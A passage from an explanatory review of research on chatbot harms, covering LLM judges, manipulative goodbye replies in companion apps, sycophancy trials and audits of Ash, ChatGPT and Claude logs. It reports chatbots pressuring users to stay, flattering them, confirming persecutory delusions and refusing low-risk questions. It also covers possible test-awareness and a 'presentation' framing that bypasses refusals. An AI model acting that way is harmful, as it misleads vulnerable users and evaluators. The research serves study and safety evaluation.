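| Vowels and colleagues | Identical answers | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| SIM-VAIL | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The judges agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other. As in Chi and colleagues' study, pooling several opinions may explain part of this advantage, since DistressBench uses the majority verdict of three models and K-Bench compares its judge with a consensus of clinicians. The 94.2% also includes many easy items. On clinical judgement, where nearly every chatbot did well, the judge matched the consensus every time. On the severity of suicide risk, it matched only 77.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed in 65.7% of cases. A correlation of 0.49 is weaker still, with the judge's scores accounting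 for only about a quarter of the variation in the clinicians' ratings.

Agreement on individual criteria also doesn't show that the total score measures good care. Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between a reply's score and the clinicians' overall opinion of it, and they advise against treating the score as a measure of care.

A judge may also favour its own family of models. In SIM-VAIL, Claude models played the users and judged the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest, with an average score of 1.02. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.9. That is still well below the next best chatbot's 3.02, but the 3.02 comes from the original setup, so the two figures are not strictly comparable and the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

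A chatbot might recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would with a real person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* checked for this and reports no conversation in which the chatbot recognised the audit. However, the check can detect only recognition that shows up in the transcript, and a chatbot could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

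Vowels and colleagues withhold their patient prompts, and Rein and colleagues hold back half of their conversations, so that developers can't train a chatbot on the exact cases. But a new case may still resemble a test if the user is articulate and cooperative and discloses each symptom on cue. If newer models are better at detecting this resemblance, some of the improvement that Transluce measured may disappear with real users. A developer could check by comparing its chatbot's replies to simulated users with its replies to similar messages from real users in its logs.

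## Experiments with people: do manner and repetition cause harm?

A simulated user can't lose confidence, put off an apology or start to miss a chatbot, so researchers test for these effects by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots that behave differently and comparing the groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot and not from the kind of person who likes it. This applies only to what the researchers assigned. If participants who choose to chat for longer turn out to be lonelier, their loneliness may have been a result of the chatting or the reason for it.

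### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion apps put pressure on users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often this happens. GPT-4o chatted briefly with chatbots on six apps, and the researchers then sent a goodbye and read the reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used emotional pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did so in 200 replies. Users meet such replies less often than these figures suggest, because only about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chats with people contained a goodbye.

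The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
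| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

People were randomly assigned to a reply, and all five manipulative replies kept them significantly longer than the control did. Cohen's *d* measures the size of such an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. For time spent, *d* was 1.02 for the hint and between 0.38 and 0.60 for the other replies. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, makes the effect seem larger than it is, because the control group wrote almost nothing. The hint kept people for about 82 extra seconds.

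An ordinary message filter would probably pass most of these replies. It might flag the grabbed arm as violence, but the hint contains nothing forbidden and would be unremarkable in the middle of a conversation. The hint pressures the user to stay because it comes just after they have decided to leave, so the harm depends on timing as well as wording. A filter that received the goodbye together with the reply could catch it, but only if the developer had set the filter to check for pressure to stay.

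In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't require a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

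A third experiment suggests that complaints would be a poor way to find the most effective hooks. In it, 1,137 people each read one reply, and all five hooks were rated more manipulative than a plain goodbye. The replies with the pleading and the grabbed arm made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the reply with the hint did neither.

These experiments measured engagement but did not measure health. Losing a minute and a half once is trivial, but someone who says goodbye at one in the morning could lose real sleep if it happens every night. None of the experiments repeated the replies over days or weeks.

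### Flattery after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong, and read a single reply. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

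| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, endorsed minus criticised | Willingness to repair the relationship, endorsed minus criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects again resulted from the condition participants were assigned to. They were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsing condition.

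Neither a friendly, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to either outcome. So people's judgement changed because of the endorsement, which Chi and colleagues' raters had found hard to agree on, rather than the warmth. A message filter would normally pass both the warm and the cold version, since neither contains anything forbidden. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who admits doing something wrong and is told, "You did what's right for you".

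Participants preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. They compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one, so some of the difference they measured may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to build because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

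In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by using a second call to a language model to remove validating language from each reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This is not a failed replication, because Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but it gives some reason to think that disapproval produced part of the effect they found.

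The same team also tested repetition. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result in the sycophantic group | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
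| Preference for close people over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker | 0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

People in the sycophantic group saw others as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The difference was small, at a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups didn't finish all 12 conversations, though the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the groups.

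The design may overstate the harm flattery does in everyday chats, because the topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which gave flattery more chance to do harm than most chats do. It may also understate the harm, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, while a commercial one might store the user's grievances and bring them up again.

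When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering a choice of personalities would therefore not protect most users from flattery.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

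Kirk and her team varied a broader kind of manner, including humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), they describe how they controlled the strength of this behaviour. As an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a vector **v** that pushes these numbers towards relationship-seeking replies. If **h** is the model's ordinary internal state, the altered state is

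**h**′ = **h** + λ**v**.

The chatbot was most sociable at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Users can't easily override this setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they can with a written instruction.

The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows the average effect of positive values of λ compared with negative ones.

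| Outcome | Difference | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | 0 to 100 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | 0 to 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | 0 to 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 0 to 100 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Standard deviations |
| Social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Standard deviations |

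The sociable chatbot clearly increased attachment but did not change health. The health result is more informative than most null results because the plausible range in brackets is narrow, which makes a substantial average harm or benefit within a month unlikely.

Attachment and enjoyment also moved in different directions. In the first session, people found the sociable chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the same period. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a mild form of dependence, in which someone wants a thing more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

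number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

There was about one extra case of harm for every 23 people who used the sociable chatbot, or about four per 100, and one extra case for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. But "harm" here means only that someone's ratings fitted the pattern, and no doctor diagnosed anything. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people may feel a little sad at the end of any daily habit.

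Warmth increased attachment most around λ = 0.5 and less at 1, where people seem to have found it excessive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 corresponds to about 0.28, which is closer to 0.5 than to 1. A filter set to catch passionate declarations would therefore miss the replies that increase attachment most. An ordinary filter would flag little at any of the five settings, because jokes and friendly questions don't violate policy.

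The trial also provides some evidence that repetition matters. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the sociable chatbot had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companions. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each.

The conversation topic had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters with the chatbot were 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to it only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

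### Voice, conversation type and heavy use

The best-known trial of chatbot use, from MIT and OpenAI, lasted equally long but found no clear effect of the type of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided 981 people into nine groups, combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. An early version of the paper reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but this advantage faded with heavy use. In the revised version, neither voice nor conversation type had a significant effect.

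The finding that attracted the most attention is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, and heavy use may not be the cause, because in the study of adolescents that Diel and colleagues cite, distress came before dependence on chatbots. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot more and others to use it less.

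The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or harmed people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper that also analyses usage logs, acknowledges this. It adds that 28 days may be too short, and that assigning people topics and voices they wouldn't have chosen may have weakened their emotional involvement.

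### Benefits and the choice of comparison

Other experiments have found that chatbots can make people feel better, at least briefly. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's momentary well-being more than journaling did, particularly when the topic was negative. It is still unclear whether the improvement lasts.

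A two-week trial suggests that this relief may not last. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot did no better than the journal. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because a conversation can provide relief for an evening without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later. Similarly, in Kirk and colleagues' study, the sociable chatbot slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month.

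A trial can also find no effect because it is too small. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.20 on social satisfaction. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

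Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse. This is another correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to see it that way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks after the trial. This weakens the claim that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, though people paid to try Replika may respond differently from those who seek it out.

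*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people said whether they wanted support from an AI or a human, but didn't always get their choice. In a sample of 487 people, 332 chose the AI, and 149 of them talked to a human instead. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but talking to it changed later preferences even among those who hadn't. Some participants got the AI because finding human partners took too long, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. The results still suggest that trials that assign people a chatbot may underestimate the benefits for those who want one.

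An app's design may matter as well. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found benefits from Flourish, the app that never pressured users to stay when they said goodbye in the audit. When the researchers asked about the experience of using it, 58% of the participants whose answers they analysed mentioned better well-being unprompted. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and people who know they are using a well-being app may expect to feel better.

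### Rare harms, slow harms and missing participants

Even the largest of these trials is too small to detect a severe harm that affects one user in several thousand. If a harm has probability *p* for each person, the chance of no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. Even if none of the 2,028 people in the month-long trial had fallen into a delusion like that of Allan Brooks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 680, or almost 15,000 people on a service with ten million users.

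Averages can also hide harm, because a chatbot that helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly may show no overall effect. Researchers can check whether some groups respond differently. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no sign that people with fewer social ties were more affected by flattery. But these comparisons need more participants than estimating the average effect does, and they can detect harm to vulnerable people only if those people are in the trial.

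The participants in these experiments often differ from the people who seem most at risk. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were teenagers, while Kirk and colleagues recruited adults, and the average participant in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues was 38. Someone in a psychotic episode is unlikely to complete 20 short conversations and questionnaires for pay. Researchers must also keep the risk low under ethics rules, so they monitor participants and avoid the most dangerous topics. These precautions are right, but they remove the conditions in which severe harm seems most likely.

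These trials lasted weeks at most, so they can't show effects that take years to develop. Surveys can run longer. 404 Media describes one that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. Participants chose how much to use chatbots, so the survey can't establish whether chatbot use caused the loneliness. The results for heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial have the same problem. Assigning people a companion chatbot for several years would be expensive, and many in the control group would probably get one of their own.

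### The missing trials on belittling and late help

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that belittles them and then measured the harm. The closest experiments concern bluntness and rudeness. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared several styles of chatbot feedback, and some participants called the direct style rude or judgemental. One said the chatbot seemed to think they were an idiot. However, the style was meant to be direct, not demeaning, and the complaints about condescension came from written comments.

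In *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014), 34 people compared conversations with a deliberately negative chatbot and a neutral one. They rated the negative one as much ruder but no less humanlike. The ratings show that people can recognise rudeness from a chatbot, but they don't show whether it makes people doubt themselves or stop asking for help.

Researchers could test the effects of mild belittling at low risk by having students revise with a chatbot. The chatbot would give every student the same correct explanations, either respectfully or with remarks like the one Lena received about "something simpler that you can handle". An ordinary filter would probably pass both versions. Afterwards, the researchers could measure the students' confidence and whether they asked another question, and then explain the experiment to them.

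Nobody appears to have tested late referral in a randomised trial either, and the obvious design would be unethical because it would withhold a crisis line from someone in danger. A company could instead give a randomly chosen half of its consenting users a chatbot with a faster detector, such as the system from Areias and colleagues, while the other half kept the current one. Researchers could then compare how soon each group reached human help, and nobody would get less support than they would have had without the trial.

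## Logs of deployed systems: how often these patterns occur and what developers do about them

A company's logs can hold millions of conversations, enough to count events that are too rare to show up in a trial with 2,000 volunteers. They also record what people type when they aren't taking part in a study. But nobody assigned these users to a chatbot at random, so researchers can use the logs to measure how often a pattern occurs but not to determine what caused it. Outsiders rarely get access to the logs, so most published counts come from companies studying their own products.

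### Missed warnings in conversations with Ash

Slingshot AI built Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,000 real Ash conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection. Ash itself is meant to recognise a risk and recommend a crisis line. Separately, a classifier checks the user's messages in two stages. The first stage turns the text into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything possibly relevant, because its developers tuned it to miss as little as possible. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and dismisses false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources,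 and Ash's replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns.

The researchers ran a model judge four times on every conversation to find what the classifier had missed. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive runs needed for the judge to flag one | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
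| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources either | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists saw a risk, but Ash had already given crisis resources in 77 of them. Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. That rate is low partly because at least 264 of the 800 contained no risk. The three failures are 3.75% of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed.

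The classifier's sensitivity is uncertain because the psychologists didn't read the 456 conversations that both it and the judge had flagged. If all 456 contained a real risk, the classifier missed 80 of 536 risky conversations, or about 15%. If some were false alarms, it missed a larger share.

All three failures involved self-harm, and whether such conversations count as failures depends heavily on the standard used. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm without mentioning any resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. The researchers cautiously counted all three as failures, but the third may have been a good conversation.

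Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had flagged. They found a risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. This limit is weak because only 1% of the sample contained any risk, so failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing in half of the risky ones. With no failures among six cases, the failure rate for risky conversations could still be as high as 39%. The larger audit suggests it is much lower, provided the judge missed little.

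The audit checked whether crisis resources appeared, but not how soon they appeared or how Ash spoke to the user. It didn't cover dependence, delusions or eating disorders.

### What the tests had not included

Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published tests on Ash's language model, without the classifier or the banner, and on several general-purpose models. Two had become too easy to be informative, as nearly every model scored close to 100% on refusing plainly dangerous requests and on resisting a user who tried to persuade it over several turns.

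In a third test, researchers asked the models for harmful information about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time, while the six other models ranged from 17.2% to 52%. But when the researchers added "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate on the self-harm and suicide prompts rose from 0.4% to 10%. A score that changes this much with one added sentence is a poor guide to how often a model will give harmful responses in use.

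The fourth test raises the opposite worry, that Ash may be too cautious. Ash gave direct answers only about 5% of the time to suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low in risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Three versions of GPT-5 did so 100% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

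Real users also expressed risk in ways that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. One user invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in shapes and colours, the classifier raised no alarm, but Ash recognised the code and gave crisis resources. As in the invented conversation about heart tablets, the later messages made no sense without the earlier ones.

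### From small percentages to numbers of people

Ash's users came for mental-health support. Risk is rarer among users of a general-purpose chatbot, but it can affect far more people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's users who show each of three signs in a given week, and the company doesn't appear to have published newer estimates. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites over 800 million weekly users for 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI put the number at more than one billion. The last column of the table assumes that the shares have stayed the same.

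| Sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap, because one person may show several signs, so they can't be added together.

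OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter such figures, because false alarms weigh heavily when real cases are rare. If *p* is the true share of users who show a sign, and *S* and *C* are again sensitivity and specificity, the share that a detector flags is

*q* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − (1 − *C*)) / (*S* − (1 − *C*)).

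Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of the real cases. The sensitivity and specificity here are made up, because OpenAI gives no margin of error for its estimates.

| Specificity | True share | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 |

Changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point cuts the estimate by two thirds. Even the lowest estimate is half a million people in one week. The number would be higher over a year, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

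These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use chatbots, and some will tell a chatbot about them. Nguyen and colleagues also coded attachment and harm separately and found that attachment does not amount to harm.

OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages, or about one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

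### A few users account for much of the emotional use

Emotional conversations are spread unevenly across users, which a single share for all users doesn't show. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* measured this spread with 25 classifiers, each a single question put to a language model. Five assess the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Of the other 20, which are more specific, 12 concern the user's messages (for example, whether the user is seeking support), six concern the chatbot's messages (for example, whether it calls the user "honey"), and two concern an exchange between them.

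Each specific question is linked to one or more of the broad ones, and the software runs it only if at least one of those got a "yes". This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content.

In the basic version, the software applies the specific questions to each message, and a single "yes" marks the whole conversation. Long conversations therefore produce more false alarms, as they do with MindGuard. To analyze ChatGPT's logs, the researchers instead had the language model assess each conversation in a single pass.

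Researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million English-language voice conversations without anyone reading them. They then examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of the classifiers flagged most of these users in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. They flagged the top tenth regularly, and a few people in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also followed users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the users' lives was responsible.

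Among the roughly 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers are valid. The rates don't apply to ChatGPT today. The data come from late 2024, and in a separate sample, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations.

### Confirmed delusions and borrowed decisions

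Sharma and colleagues studied a different set of relational harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that should depend on their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what a user's own values are.

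A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated signs that a user might be easily influenced, such as vulnerability or a strong attachment to Claude.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
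| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues conservatively assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. The table counts conversations rather than people, so one person who returns every night could account for dozens.

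In some of the severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. These exchanges often went on for 30 turns or more as the supposed plot grew. In other severe cases, Claude wrote users' romantic messages for them, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Some users later regretted using its drafts, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the summaries. A list of forbidden content would cover hardly any of this, since helping someone write to a partner is an ordinary request.

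The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

With so many conversations, chance adds little uncertainty; the range for signs of distorted beliefs is only 0.045% to 0.052%. Mistakes by the software matter more. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a severe case rated as moderate counts as a success. The first step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the last two rows of the table are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Estimates could also be too high, for example if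 the software mistook fiction for sincere belief.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the preference for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

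### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, explains that safeguards can weaken in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admits that its filters sometimes let content through because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. Adjusting a threshold can help with the classifier's errors but not with the degraded safety training.

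In one of the first changes, OpenAI began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model that it said follows safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). With this rerouting, an alarm affects the next reply, which never happened with the alarms in Allan Brooks's conversations. A false alarm also does the user little harm. OpenAI has apparently not published how much rerouting improves the replies.

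In October 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 and reported three kinds of results.

| Subject | Faulty replies in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score on hard cases, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% and 91% |
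| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% and 97% |

The first column is closest to what users experience, but it gives only relative changes. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and OpenAI doesn't publish which. OpenAI also wrote the standard that defines a faulty reply.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests of emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model would probably score better on such cases even if it were no better overall, because it would get some of them right by chance. The clinicians found smaller gains, though they compared the new model with an older one and agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

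OpenAI built a new test of long conversations from realistic scenarios chosen because a model was likely to fail them. It estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. This directly addresses the weakness it had admitted in August, but OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how much of the training used long conversations. The published comparison covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, which are forbidden content, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT still notices a hint of distress late in a conversation about something else.

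ChatGPT also reminds people to take a break during long sessions. These reminders can depend on session length rather than message content, so they might reach someone whose messages each look harmless. But OpenAI gives no figures on whether people stop when they see a reminder, or whether they return soon afterward.

### Alerts to other people

A better reply still leaves the user alone with the chatbot, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a way to involve someone else. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the role. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the case. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm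 came up in a worrying way.

OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. That time adds to the detection delay, and the contact may not look at the message until the next morning. OpenAI has not published actual review times or data on how many people signed up or whether anyone got help sooner.

The feature extends OpenAI's existing alerts to parents, which have a poor record in outside tests. Fowler's testers received no alerts after long conversations about self-harm, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of the same failure. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas.

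Human reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. If 1.5 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning and each case takes five minutes to review, the work would take roughly 125,000 hours a week, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact avoids most of this work because it applies only to users who have signed up.

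Slingshot AI ran into the same limit on a much smaller scale. In September, 231 of the 276 conversations that its psychologists read contained no risk. The researchers raised the judge's threshold for December because there was too much to read. The higher threshold seems to have missed few failures, since at least three of the judge's four runs had flagged each of the three failures in September.

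### The dispute over reading whole conversations

People who want companies to monitor whole conversations point to crises that nobody else could have noticed, such as Sophie Rottenberg's, which NPR reported. The Ash user's code shows how a filter can fail when it lacks the earlier messages. The danger can also be spread over several conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI was working on a way for ChatGPT to remember that a user had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier chat.

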